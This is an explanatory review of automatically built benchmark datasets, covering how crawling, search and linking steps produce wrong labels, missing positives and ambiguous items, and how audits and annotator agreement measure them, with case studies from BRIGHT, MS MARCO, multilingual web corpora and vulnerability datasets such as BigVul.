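# Automatically Built Benchmark Datasets: Label Noise, Annotator Agreement and Relevance Audits

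## What is an automatically built benchmark, and what can be wrong with it?

A benchmark is a set of test cases and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Each test case is an *item*, such as a question paired with a web page, or a bug report paired with the software tests that a repair must pass. Every item has a *label*, the answer or mark that counts as correct. Researchers also call the label the reference, gold or ground truth, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about a hundred critical studies.

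The *score* is usually the share of items on which a model's output matches the label. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly, for a score of 86%. Treating this as the model's accuracy assumes that all 500 labels are correct. If 40 are wrong, the model may have answered anywhere from 390 to 470 questions correctly, and the score alone can't narrow that range.

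In an automatically built benchmark, programs do most of the collecting and labelling. They download material that people published for other purposes, pick out likely items and derive each label from a connection between two records. Several familiar datasets were built this way, at least in part. SWE-bench pairs bug reports from GitHub with the code changes that fixed them, and uses the projects' own tests to check a model's fix. ImageNet contains photographs found by searching for each category on image search engines, and online workers then confirmed what each one showed. MS MARCO pairs questions that people typed into Bing with passages that a search system returned for them.

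### Why builders crawl

Writing items by hand is still common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found new handwritten items in 43.3% of them, items from older benchmarks in 42.6% and items generated by a language model in 31.2%. The shares overlap because about two thirds of the benchmarks mix sources. But handwritten sets tend to stay small. For example, NuclearQA, a test of nuclear engineering, has 100 questions, all written by experts, who also had to help mark the answers. *NuclearQAv2* (2026) argues for combining experts with automatic generation, because expert work alone costs too much to extend and automatic work alone risks poorer items.

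Building a benchmark automatically can take far less time and money than building it by hand. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds MMBench, a multiple-choice test of how well models understand images, from newly collected web pictures. One rebuild produces 5,900 items in one to two hours for about $30. The paper says a hand-built set of that size would take one to two months and cost thousands to tens of thousands of dollars, though it takes those figures from earlier studies.

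Speed matters because benchmarks go out of date. Models train on web text, and a model that saw the test items in training can repeat the answers. Eriksson and colleagues recount a 2023 test in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added to the programming-contest site Codeforces before 5 September 2021, but none added later. Even without such leaks, a fixed benchmark becomes less useful as models improve and their scores bunch near the top. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026) gives this weakness of hand-curated sets as a reason to automate. Liu and colleagues therefore limit their keyword image searches to pictures uploaded within the past year. The gain seems real but modest. They compared a model's confidence on each question with its confidence on a paraphrase, since a gap may mean the model memorised the wording. The average gap was 0.0118 on the old benchmark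 and 0.0060 on the new one.

Problems crawled from the web may not be new to the models being tested. In another example from the Stanford chapter, a builder scrapes coding problems from a popular tutorial site, and the top-scoring models are exactly those that trained on the site. The rankings barely change from run to run, but they measure memorization of the problems.

The other attraction is realism. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used complete real-world tasks. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) collect programming tasks from GitHub, and prefer real bug reports because invented ones may lack their noise and ambiguity. There is some evidence that real material helps. In *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write literature-search queries from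 comments on OpenReview, a site where conferences publish their peer reviews. In blind comparisons, annotators (people who label or judge items) rated these queries as tied with human-written ones 78% of the time, and preferred them to queries a model had written unaided 88% of the time. The model also had human queries to imitate, so the comments do not account for the whole result.

### From crawl to release

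Suppose a builder wants to test whether AI models can tell if a web page answers a question, and needs 10,000 question-and-page pairs. A program first *crawls* public question-and-answer forums, downloading threads and the pages that people cite in them. In the *search step*, it picks candidates by query, keyword, classifier or retrieval score. Here it might keep threads that have an accepted answer with at least one link. In the *linking step*, it pairs each question with the page that the accepted answer cites and labels the pair "relevant" because of that citation, before anyone has read the question and the page side by side.

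Next, *filters* remove duplicates and very short pages, and perhaps pairs rejected by a *model judge*, an AI model used in place of a human judge. Some builders add a *failure screen*, which keeps only items that chosen models get wrong, to make the benchmark harder. In a *relevance audit*, annotators then read a sample of pairs and decide whether each page matches its question. The builder releases the 10,000 pairs with the audit's error rate and a measure of how much the annotators agreed, often Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

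A real pipeline discards far more than it keeps. Badertdinov and colleagues started from GitHub pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code, and ended with these numbers:

| Stage | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
| Crawl of public GitHub activity | 29,511,758 |
| Search: the change includes tests | 8,593,722 |
| Link: it also names a reported issue that it resolves | 805,598 |
| Filter: the project meets thresholds such as popularity | 583,809 |
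| Filter: the project installs, and some test fails before the fix and passes after it | 41,349 |
| Filter: model judges find the issue text clear enough | 33,049 |
| Filter: test results stay the same over three runs | 32,079 |

About one pull request in 920 makes it into the dataset. Many of the others were probably good repairs whose programmers never mentioned an issue number, or whose projects the installing program could not get to run. The program tried to install each project once and succeeded with only about 20% of them. The dataset is mainly training material for coding models, and nobody checked it item by item, but benchmark builders use the same kind of automated methods. *SWE-Bench++* (2025), for example, also requires a change that explicitly resolves an issue and includes changes to the tests, in a project with more than 10,000 lines of code.

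### Wrong labels, missing positives and ambiguous items

A *wrong label* marks an incorrect item as correct. A *missing positive* is an item that should have a positive label but has none, because the search or linking step never reached it. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, found both errors in a single question from HotpotQA, a question set that draws on Wikipedia. The question asks when the world's premier professional ice hockey league was established. One passage with a positive label was about the Minnesota Wild, a team in that league, and gave 1997, the year the team was founded. A passage with the right year, 1917, was counted as irrelevant.

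Nobody had judged the 1917 passage irrelevant. Thakur and colleagues explain that in sparsely labelled collections such as MS MARCO, annotators saw a few passages from one search system and picked the good ones. Later users treated every other passage in the collection as irrelevant, including those no annotator had seen.

Missing positives can far outnumber wrong labels. *Benchmarking and Enabling Efficient Chinese Medical Retrieval via Asymmetric Encoders* (2026) used GPT-4o to re-judge the top 50 documents for each query in an existing medical benchmark, and found an average of 0.26 wrong positives and 8.56 missing ones per query. Those counts are uncertain because GPT-4o's relevance judgments can differ considerably from people's. On 670 pairs that Thakur and colleagues gave to human annotators, its kappa with the humans was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.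 *Completing Missing Annotation* (Ban, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives more reliable counts. Its method has two copies of a model argue opposite sides of each case and sends the unresolved 3.5% to people. On pairs that experts had also labelled, the automatic decisions were 95.2% accurate, averaged over relevant and irrelevant cases. The method found 29,824 missing positives in two widely used search benchmarks that originally had 6,976 positives.

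An audit that counts wrong labels and missing labels as the same error can mislead. In *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025), researchers hand-checked 150 websites from a set that a model had sorted into subject categories. The labels matched exactly for 86 sites, or 57%. For another 47, the automatic labels were correct but incomplete. The other 17 had a label that the human check did not support. The error rate is therefore 43% if an incomplete list of categories counts as an error, and 11% if it does not.

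An *ambiguous item* differs from both, because two careful people can label it differently without either making a mistake. Thakur and colleagues cite the MS MARCO query "name meaning yin and yang", for which many passages give different but equally acceptable answers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) separates annotation errors from differences that come from the task itself. Errors result from sloppiness, misread instructions and faulty interfaces, and better training and guidelines reduce them, but the differences that come from the task remain. The paper cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences between AI answers, in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

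*Label noise* covers both wrong labels and disputable ones, which need different remedies. A wrong label needs correcting, and a missing positive calls for a wider search. An ambiguous item needs to be reworded, given several accepted answers, or removed. Thakur and colleagues dropped any query for which their model judges found more than seven missing positives, reasoning that a question with so many answers was probably too vague to be useful.

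### The 10,000 pairs in numbers

We can assume for illustration that 95% of the invented benchmark's crawled pages are usable, and the rest are error notices, login screens and the like. Of the links, 90% are right, meaning that the cited page answers the question and is not a home page or background reading. Of the labels, 95% still hold, and the others were right once but the page or the facts have since changed.

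A pair is sound only if all three steps succeed. If the failures are independent, the share of sound pairs is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 81%. Roughly 1,880 of the 10,000 pairs would then be bad, even though no step fails more than 10% of the time.

If the faults aren't independent, the share of sound pairs can be anywhere from 80% to 90%. There are 500 unusable pages, 1,000 wrong links and 500 stale labels. If no pair has more than one fault, 2,000 of the 10,000 pairs are bad and 80% are sound. If the faults overlap as much as possible, every pair with an unusable page or a stale label also has a wrong link, and 90% are sound. The 81% estimate, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the worst case. Overlap seems more likely than not, since a site that has shut down can cause both an unusable page and a wrong link. If all 500 unusable pages also had wrong links, and stale labels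 fell at random, 85.5% of the pairs would be sound.

Human labelling errors cluster too. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) estimates, using a statistical model, that error varies more between documents than between annotators, and that ambiguous items are about nine times as likely to be mislabelled. The ninefold figure is probably somewhat too high, because the measure of ambiguity came from the same annotations.

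Clustering improves the total but can still make part of the benchmark unreliable. If 1,000 of the questions concern current events and all 500 stale labels fall among them, half the labels on that subject are out of date, even though the rate for the whole set is still 5%.

The result also depends on what each percentage refers to. If the builder measured the 90% only on usable pages, and the 95% only on usable pages with correct links, multiplying the rates gives the exact answer without assuming independence. The range from 80% to 90% applies when each rate describes the full 10,000.

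This arithmetic does not account for missing positives. The 10,000 questions and 10,000 pages form 100 million possible pairs, and only 10,000 of them have a label. A page collected for one question may well answer another, and a search engine tested on the set will then score lower for returning it for that question.

### Why people check only a sample

If three annotators each spend three minutes on a pair, reading all 10,000 pairs takes them 1,500 hours in total, and reading a sample of 300 takes 45. Some builders do have people work on every item, but their benchmarks are small. *BOXBOX* (2026) cut 103,475 candidate software projects down to 100 tasks, with an average of 9.1 hours of curation per task. Owners who frequently rebuild a benchmark don't have time for that, and *REAP* (2026) gives this as its reason for automating the verification of its coding tasks.

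Most builders check a sample and report the result. Liu and colleagues sampled 10% of the images for each task, three times, and found 96.06% of the answers correct. If that rate holds for the whole dataset, about 230 of their 5,900 items have wrong answers that nobody has identified.

*Human calibration* means using a small set of careful human labels to measure the errors of automatic labels or a model judge and, where possible, correct them. Measuring the errors is simple. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from peer reviews, 300 claims have hand-made labels, and the automatic labels match 271 of them, or 90.3%.

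*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula from 1978 to correct for a model judge's errors. The paper applies it to judges that grade models' answers, but it works equally well for judges that check labels. Suppose a judge passes 78.7% of the 10,000 pairs. On the calibration sample, it passes 90% of the pairs that people call sound and rejects 70% of those they call unsound. The corrected share of sound pairs is the pass rate plus the rejection rate for unsound pairs minus one, divided by the sum of the two accuracy rates minus one. Here that is (0.787 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.70 − 1), or about 81%. In one case that Lee and colleagues work through, with a judge of this quality, about 200 human labels are enough to make the uncertainty interval less than ten percentage points wide. The method treats the human labels as the truth, so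 it inherits the annotators' errors.

Calibration can also expose a weak filter. Badertdinov and colleagues tested their judge for unclear bug reports on 1,699 SWE-bench items, each labeled by three annotators. With the instructions they chose, 83% of the reports the judge flagged were also unclear to the annotators, but it flagged only about a tenth of all the unclear ones. The human standard was strict, since one annotator's objection was enough to count a report as unclear, and the final pipeline required three judges to approve each report, but many unclear reports must still have passed.

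Missing positives need a separate check, because a sample of labelled pairs contains none of them. Wei and colleagues had experts read 150 of their 2,095 query-and-paper pairs, and the experts judged 96.7% relevant. To find missing positives, they had a model read the full text of the 30 most likely other papers for each query and remove any that also matched. Their full collection holds 73,973 papers.

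## How does searching crawled sources produce wrong and missing labels?

A search step looks for a concept that a person can recognise but a program can't, such as "pages that help to answer this question" or "text in Shona". The builder therefore has the program match a substitute, such as keywords, a classifier's output or a similarity score, which never fits the concept exactly. For example, *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues, 2021) gives two passages for "what is ladder move", a Bing query in MS MARCO. The passage labelled positive is about climbing the corporate ladder, and the other explains the "move" instruction in ladder logic, a language for programming industrial machines. Both match the words in the query, but the person who compared them preferred the one on ladder logic. Keyword searches for security fixes in software projects have the same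 problem.

The program then treats the best match as correct, although a search can return a best match even when the collection holds nothing suitable. Builders of translation data, for example, search text in two languages for the sentences whose meanings score as most similar, and record each pair as a translation. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (*Quality at a Glance*, 2021) found a pair in which the English sentence named Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK and the Dutch one named Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands.

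Processing the pages adds further errors. Converting a web page to plain text can leave menus and contact links behind, and cutting it into passages can split a sentence in two. Text that appears on several pages enters the collection several times, sometimes with a positive label on only one copy. Everything the search did not return then counts as irrelevant. BRIGHT, a 2024 benchmark, is a good example of these errors because two other teams have since examined its collections in detail.

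### Building BRIGHT from StackExchange posts

*BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024) tests retrievers, the programs that search a collection for passages relevant to a query. Its queries are meant to share few words with their relevant passages, so that finding the passages takes some reasoning. Of the 1,384 queries, 749 come from seven sites on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. The rest are coding and mathematics problems.

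For the StackExchange part, annotators browsed posts from newest to oldest. They kept posts with an answer that linked to a web page and had either been accepted by the asker or received more than five votes. The post's title and text became the query. Annotators then opened the linked pages, discarded those that didn't help answer the question, split the others into passages and marked the useful passages as positive. To make the test harder, they searched Google for the post's title, or for keywords that a language model had drawn from it, and collected up to five pages per query that were on the same topic but didn't help answer the question. A computer science student made the first annotations, and two PhD students from the relevant field checked them. The dataset includes only annotations that all three agreed on.

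This is much more careful than labelling a page "relevant" because of the link alone. But relevant passages can still go unlabelled afterwards, when the builders merge the passages for each site into one collection and count every passage as negative for a query unless it is one of that query's positives. The biology collection has 103 queries and 57,359 passages, and only about 370 of the 5.9 million possible pairs have a positive label. Annotators judged each query against its own linked pages and Google results. The recipe did not include comparing it with the passages collected for the other 102 queries, some of which may also be relevant.

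Newer benchmarks build on this method. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) starts from BRIGHT's StackExchange part, and *MM-BRIGHT* (Abdallah, Mounis and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to posts with pictures. MM-BRIGHT's annotators also used Google's Gemini to look for relevant pages that the answers had not linked. Even so, its biology collection averages 1.2 positives per query among 89,435 passages. GPT-4o rated the dataset's quality, but it rated only queries and their positive passages, so this check could not reveal missing positives.

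Builders can reduce missing labels with extra work. *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark whose queries and documents mix text and images, instructed annotators to look for similar queries and mark documents across them. People later checked 120 documents that the best retriever had ranked highly in each of two groups of tasks, and found that 2.5% in one group and 3.3% in the other were relevant but labeled negative.

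### Fragments, empty passages and duplicates

Sharifymoghaddam, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT*, counted the faults that extraction had left in the collections. Their figures for the seven StackExchange sites total 511,497 passages, of which about 5,700 are empty, 94,000 (18%) have fewer than five tokens (words or parts of words), and 103,000 (20%) are surplus copies of another passage. The rates vary widely by site, with surplus copies making up 38% of the Stack Overflow collection and 3% of the earth science one. The LeetCode collection, which came from archives of programming problems and code, has none of these faults.

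Many of the fragments come from how BRIGHT's builders split pages. According to *BRIGHT+* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025), they split the text at line breaks and then limited each piece to a fixed length, which can turn a menu entry into a passage of its own. One passage from an economics page begins with a "Home" link and ends with a "Contact Us" link. Another passage breaks off at "Since then, it", and the next begins "has started again rising".

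Most of the fragments and copies do little harm to the scores because they are irrelevant to every query. A duplicate matters when one copy has a positive label and the others don't, because a retriever can't distinguish between identical copies. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues therefore labeled every copy positive if one of them was, and scored four retrieval systems again.

They used nDCG@10, which divides the relevance of each of a system's first ten results by the logarithm of one more than its rank, so that lower places count for less. It then adds up these values and divides the total by the highest total any ordering could reach. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average for first-stage retrieval, the initial search before another model reorders the results, rose by 0.1 to 0.4 points. The best system gained the most, going from 42.4 to 42.8 overall and from 36.2 to 37.6 on Stack Overflow.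 Better systems find more of the unlabelled copies, so the wrong labels lower their scores more. When a language model reordered the results, the gain was 0.2 to 0.5 points.

Chen and colleagues went further and rebuilt the seven collections. Their program, which uses language models throughout, removes menus, banners and other page furniture, and then divides the cleaned text wherever the topic changes. It reduced the 511,497 passages to 18,187. They also ran the cleaning and the re-splitting separately. These are the average nDCG@10 scores for four retrievers, of which BM25 matches words and the others compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning:

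| Retriever | Original BRIGHT | Cleaned only | Re-split only | Cleaned and re-split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 17.2 | 9.7 | 18.7 | 17.7 |
| BGE | 15.2 | 15.6 | 32.1 | 31.5 |
| GritLM | 20.6 | 10.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| QWEN2 | 22.8 | 22.8 | 45.2 | 42.6 |

Cleaning alone raised BGE's score by only 0.4 points, left QWEN2's unchanged and lowered the other two, so the large gains come from the new way of splitting. Those gains don't measure how much noise had lowered the retrievers' scores, because the new collection has about one twenty-eighth as many passages, which makes it easier to put a good one in the top ten. When Chen and colleagues had one model answer the questions from the retrieved passages and another grade the answers, the average grade rose only from 58.4 to 60.4. Their program also used a cautious prompt for text with positive labels and an aggressive one for everything else,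 which may have left differences that a retriever can detect.

### Passages that nobody judged

Neither repair corrects the label of a passage that gives the same help as a positive one in different words, so the passage stays labelled negative until someone reads it. Search researchers have long handled this by *pooling*. At TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, many teams submit ranked results for the same queries. The organisers merge the top results, often ten or more, from every submission, and annotators judge each document in this pool. Documents outside the pool still count as irrelevant, but if the submissions are varied, the pool should miss few relevant documents.

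How much a pool adds depends on the task. In *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026), a retrieval benchmark, pooling raised the average number of positives per query from 11.7 to 16.6 for a task on Twitter posts, but only from 10.7 to 11.3 for a task on matching mathematics problems that share a solution idea. Pooling is also labor-intensive. Arabzadeh and colleagues note that even a pool of the top three results often takes dozens of judgments per query, so traditional TREC collections have dozens of queries, while MS MARCO has thousands.

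MS MARCO's large size comes with *sparse labels*. For each query, an annotator chose from ten passages that a program had extracted from Bing's results, and was not told to find every answer or pick the best one. The full collection has 8.8 million passages. Of the 6,980 queries in the development set, which researchers use for their own tests, 94% have only one passage labeled relevant, and none has more than four.

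Because each query usually has only one positive, the leaderboard uses *mean reciprocal rank*, the average across queries of one divided by the position of the labelled passage. A system that ranks a better passage first and the labelled one second scores 0.5 on that query, instead of the 1 it would get for ranking the labelled passage first.

Arabzadeh and colleagues tested how often this happens, using a neural ranking system that had dropped to 30th on the leaderboard by early 2021. For 5,112 of the 6,980 queries, the system's top passage was not the labelled one. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, saw the two passages side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the better answer. They preferred the system's passage 58.6% of the time.

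Workers' mistakes alone can't account for this. For the other 1,868 queries, the system had ranked the labelled passage first, so workers compared it with the system's second choice. They preferred the labelled passage in 65.7% of cases. If it was always the better one, workers err in about a third of comparisons. If the labels had also always been right for the 5,112 queries, workers would have picked the system's passage in only about a third of those cases. RocketQA, the paper on the leading system at the time, reached a similar conclusion from a manual check of its own results, which judged 70% of the top-ranked unlabelled passages to be relevant.

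In a second experiment, Arabzadeh and colleagues took 500 queries and pooled only the top passage from each of the leading systems they could obtain. Workers compared the passages in pairs, and the winner became the new label. An imaginary system that always returned the old label first would score a perfect 1 on the leaderboard. With the new labels it scored 0.33, and 12 of the 16 real systems beat it. The comparison favours the real systems, because the new labels came from their own top results and the queries were ones on which the candidates differed. Even so, it means that scoring with the old labels could no longer detect some improvements.

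The old labels are not arbitrary, however. *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits* (2022) describes a test that gave each query one random relevant passage as its only label. Every system scored much lower than the best systems did on MS MARCO's own labels. Systems tuned heavily on MS MARCO seem to learn which relevant passages its annotators tended to pick. The system that scored highest on MS MARCO's labels ranked just below the median when the labels came from people's preferences.

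Research since 2025 has also found large gaps in other collections. Ban and colleagues, who found the 29,824 missing positives mentioned earlier, pooled the top ten results from 25 retrievers for 3,657 queries in MS MARCO and six other sets. On average, 17.1% of a retriever's top ten results were relevant but counted as wrong under the original labels. The share ranged from 6.5% for Contriever to 22.3% for a retriever that rewrites the query before searching, and it was generally higher for newer methods. Each retriever added to the pool turned up fewer new positives, which suggests that 25 were enough to find most of them. But a language model had already removed about 60% of the candidates as plainly irrelevant, and any relevant passages among those are still missing from the labels.

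Missing positives are most likely where many people write about the same thing. *Benchmarking and Enabling Efficient Chinese Medical Retrieval via Asymmetric Encoders* attributes the gaps in its medical data to the large numbers of similar questions and answers about certain diseases and drugs. Narrow queries have fewer possible answers. *ProSearch* (2026) is a benchmark for finding experimental protocols that meet several conditions at once. Its builders had already searched for near misses and labelled the relevant ones. When they then pooled the top ten results of 19 retrievers for 300 of the queries, only 1.86% of the newly judged passages were relevant, and the retrievers stayed in almost the same order. The average nDCG@10 still rose by 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 2.5 points on the scale used for BRIGHT. Pooling can't show how many positives remain outside the pool unless people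 also judge a sample of what every search missed.

Missing labels affect training as well as testing. Developers often train retrievers on similarly sparse labels, and *ARHN* (2026) explains that a relevant passage treated as negative teaches the model to push good answers away from the query.

### Links that Wikipedia's editors never made

Labels taken from a website's existing content have the same defect, since people don't write everything that would be useful. West, Paranjape and Leskovec (2015), in *Mining Missing Hyperlinks from Human Navigation Traces*, looked for links missing from Wikipedia using records of a game in which players try to get from one article to another by clicking links. If players often passed through an article that mentioned the target but did not link to it, a link there would probably help.

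To score such suggestions automatically, the researchers counted a suggested link as correct if it had existed for more than 30% of the article's lifetime before an editor deleted it. They labeled every other suggestion negative, including links that no editor had ever added. For example, 15% of the paths to "Inflammation" passed through "Acute (medicine)", which mentions inflammation several times but had never linked to it, so that suggestion got a negative label.

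The researchers then showed paid annotators the suggested links for 100 target articles, with ten annotators for each task, and counted a link as good if more than half of the ten approved it. The annotators marked a large fraction of the automatic negatives as positive. The researchers summarised precision, the share of the top suggestions that were correct, over the first ten places. With automatic labels, the method based on players' paths scored 43% and a method that ignored the paths scored 39%. With human labels, they scored 55% and 38%. The missing positives therefore hid most of the path-based method's advantage.

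The annotators approved only one of the randomly chosen pairs of articles and 9% of a random selection of links that Wikipedia already had, so they weren't simply lenient. A missing link is weak evidence that a page is irrelevant, and an existing link may also be weak evidence that it is relevant.

### Language labels in web-crawled text

Builders of multilingual text collections use a classifier instead of a query. They run language-identification software over web pages and label each page with the language the software assigns, such as Shona or Hawaiian. These collections are used to train language and translation models and have no questions or answer key, but their builders crawl, select and label much as benchmark builders do, so the same errors arise. Kreutzer and colleagues add that if researchers use such data as a benchmark, it may make models look better than they are.

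*Quality at a Glance* remains the best-known audit of these corpora, though it dates from 2021 and newer releases have replaced some of the versions it covers. Its 51 volunteers checked 205 corpora, each one a single language or language pair from one of five datasets. They read 100 random lines from each corpus, or every line if there were fewer. They labeled each line as correct, wrong language or not language at all, such as strings of symbols and product codes. For sentence pairs, they could also choose incorrect translation. They noted separately whether a correct line was just a short phrase or boilerplate. The volunteers were told to forgive small mistakes, so the results are closer to an upper limit on quality than to a neutral estimate.

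| Dataset | Contents | Correct, all languages counting equally | Correct, weighted by size | Corpora less than half correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | Translation pairs | 29% | 54% | 44 of 65 |
| ParaCrawl | Translation pairs | 76% | 83% | 4 of 21 |
| WikiMatrix | Translation pairs | 24% | 51% | 19 of 20 |
| OSCAR | Single-language text | 87% | 99% | 11 of 51 |
| mC4 | Single-language text | 72% | 93% | 9 of 48 |

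Of the 205 corpora, 87 were less than half correct, and the samples from 15 contained no correct lines. The team deliberately included the smallest corpora, so the averages don't describe the five datasets as a whole. The gap between the two averages helps to explain why the problems had gone unnoticed. English alone made up 43% of OSCAR's sentences. A random sample of mC4's sentences would come mostly from eight large languages with nearly perfect text, so an auditor could read it without seeing the bad corpora.

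Many of the wrong labels were on text in languages the software could not recognize. It had no "none of these" option, so it assigned the text to a language that looked similar. Much of mC4's "Shona" was Kinyarwanda, and much of its "Hawaiian" was Twi, a language of Ghana. In CCAligned, all the sampled lines labelled Urdu were correct, but almost none of those labelled Urdu in Latin letters were.

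Kreutzer and colleagues trained a stronger language classifier and used it to filter the CCAligned corpora that were less than half correct. The median share of correct lines rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, but the filter also removed about three quarters of the correct lines.

Checking a sample by hand took only two minutes to two hours. Volunteers who didn't know the language agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time on whether a CCAligned line was correct. Their judgments are too inaccurate to measure small differences but good enough to spot a corpus with hardly any usable text.

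Later audits found that some of the problems had lasted. For *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?* (2024), van Noord, Kuzman and colleagues hired two professional linguists for each of 11 European languages and sampled 200 paragraphs per language from each of up to four corpora. In mC4's Maltese sample, 164 of the 200 paragraphs were in another language. Across the seven languages that all four corpora covered, 64% of mC4's paragraphs were acceptable running text, against 84% of OSCAR's. HPLT, another multilingual collection, has since made such checks routine. For *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), native or fluent speakers of 22 languages read at least 200 documents per language. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) still lists text extraction and language identification among its difficulties, especially for smaller languages and closely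 related ones. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) proposes turning Slovak speakers' findings into automatic tests that run at every rebuild of the corpus.

Bad text did surprisingly little damage in training. van Noord and colleagues continued training a language model on each corpus for five of the languages, and CC100 gave the best results, although it had ranked third for quality. They found no sign that quality mattered much, even after they allowed for corpus size. Training uses so many lines that the good ones can outweigh the bad. A benchmark has no such protection, because each wrong label directly affects the score of every model tested.

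## How does linking one record to another produce wrong labels?

A link between two records can be accurate and still produce a wrong label, as when a forum answer cites a page only for background. Software vulnerability datasets rely on a link much like the one in SWE-bench between a bug report and the change that fixed it. These datasets are useful for studying linking errors because five teams have audited overlapping sets of them.

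A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, such as a missing check that lets a program write data past the end of the memory reserved for it. Researchers usually test a detection model by giving it one function, a named block of code that does one job, and asking whether that function is vulnerable. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers from leading security and software engineering venues and found that 88% defined the task this way. BigVul and Devign were the most popular datasets, each used in 36 papers. Researchers still use BigVul in late 2026. *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026) tests detectors on it, and *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair* (2026) takes its test functions from it but warns readers to treat numbers derived from it with caution.

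### From a vulnerability report to a labelled function

BigVul's labels start from the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability a number, a description and links to further information. Fan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries*, crawled the catalogue and kept the entries whose links led to a project's code. Their program then searched for the *commits* (sets of code changes saved together with a short message) that fixed each vulnerability. It recovered the code from just before each fix and labelled every function that the commit changed as vulnerable. Other functions in the same files became the non-vulnerable items. The published dataset covers 3,754 vulnerabilities, 4,432 commits and 11,823 vulnerable functions, or between two and three functions per commit.

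Some links were indirect. For Chrome, the catalogue led to release announcements that listed bug numbers, so the program searched a copy of Chrome's code on GitHub for those numbers. Fan and colleagues wrote that their official sources made the dataset accurate, but did not report checking a sample.

In *Devign*, Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019) searched the commit messages of four large C projects for words such as "injection". Four security researchers then spent 600 hours deciding which commits had fixed a vulnerability. They judged whole commits rather than individual functions, so every function changed by a commit they counted as a fix was labelled vulnerable.

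For *DiverseVul*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) crawled two websites that track security issues and collected the commits linked there. Developers discussing an issue also mention the commit that caused it, so the team dropped links from comments with phrases like "first included" and read every commit that changed at least ten functions. They then applied BigVul's rule to 7,514 commits, which gave 18,945 vulnerable functions.

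For any of these labels to be right, the commit must have repaired a vulnerability, and the function must be where the vulnerability was.

### Changed in the repair, but not the cause

A function label can be wrong even when the linked commit is the right one. A 2019 CVE entry for zstd, a compression library from Facebook, describes a flaw that could let an attacker write data past the end of an output buffer, a reserved stretch of memory. The fixing commit changes four functions, and BigVul labels all four vulnerable. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, ran the old code and found that one of the four wrote to the buffer without checking that there was room. In the other three, the commit had only added debugging messages.

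In many cases the extra changes are a necessary part of the repair. Risse and colleagues give the example of a function that overflows a buffer because it doesn't know the buffer's size. The programmer adds the size as an input, then has to edit every function that calls this one so that it passes the size along. All the calling functions get the vulnerable label because they changed, although nothing was wrong with them.

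Other changes have nothing to do with the flaw, because programmers commit tidying together with the fix. Chen and colleagues checked 50 functions labelled vulnerable in DiverseVul and found that 4% had the label only because a commit had changed their spacing.

Even an expert who looks for the true cause of a vulnerability may have to choose between functions. Risse and colleagues cite a study in which about a quarter of the vulnerabilities were patched in a different function from the one where the fault appears, for example where the program writes outside its memory. A dataset builder would have a reason to label either function.

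### What an audit of 300 functions found

Risse and colleagues randomly drew 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. Two security researchers on the team judged all 300 independently, reading the commit and the CVE report if there was one. They allowed themselves 15 minutes per function, and the work took more than 150 hours. They agreed on 82% of the functions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, and settled the rest by discussion.

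A function passed only if it was the source of a vulnerability. By that rule, 39 of BigVul's 100 functions were truly vulnerable, 47 of Devign's and 65 of DiverseVul's. The researchers sorted the wrong labels by cause:

| Cause of the wrong label | BigVul | Devign | DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commit did not fix a vulnerability | 13 (21%) | 27 (54%) | 1 (3%) |
| The function changed only as a consequence of the repair | 29 (48%) | 19 (38%) | 23 (66%) |
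| The change to the function was unrelated to the repair | 19 (31%) | 4 (8%) | 11 (31%) |
| All wrong labels | 61 | 50 | 35 |

For the remaining three Devign functions, neither researcher could decide in the time allowed.

The number of wrong commits in a dataset depends on how its builders found the commits. DiverseVul took its commits from issue trackers, where people who knew the projects had already linked each commit to a flaw, and only one of its 35 errors was a wrong commit. In Devign, more than half of the errors were wrong commits. Risse and colleagues blame the keyword search and write that Devign's builders used nothing else. But the commits also went through 600 hours of manual review, which must have let many of the wrong ones through.

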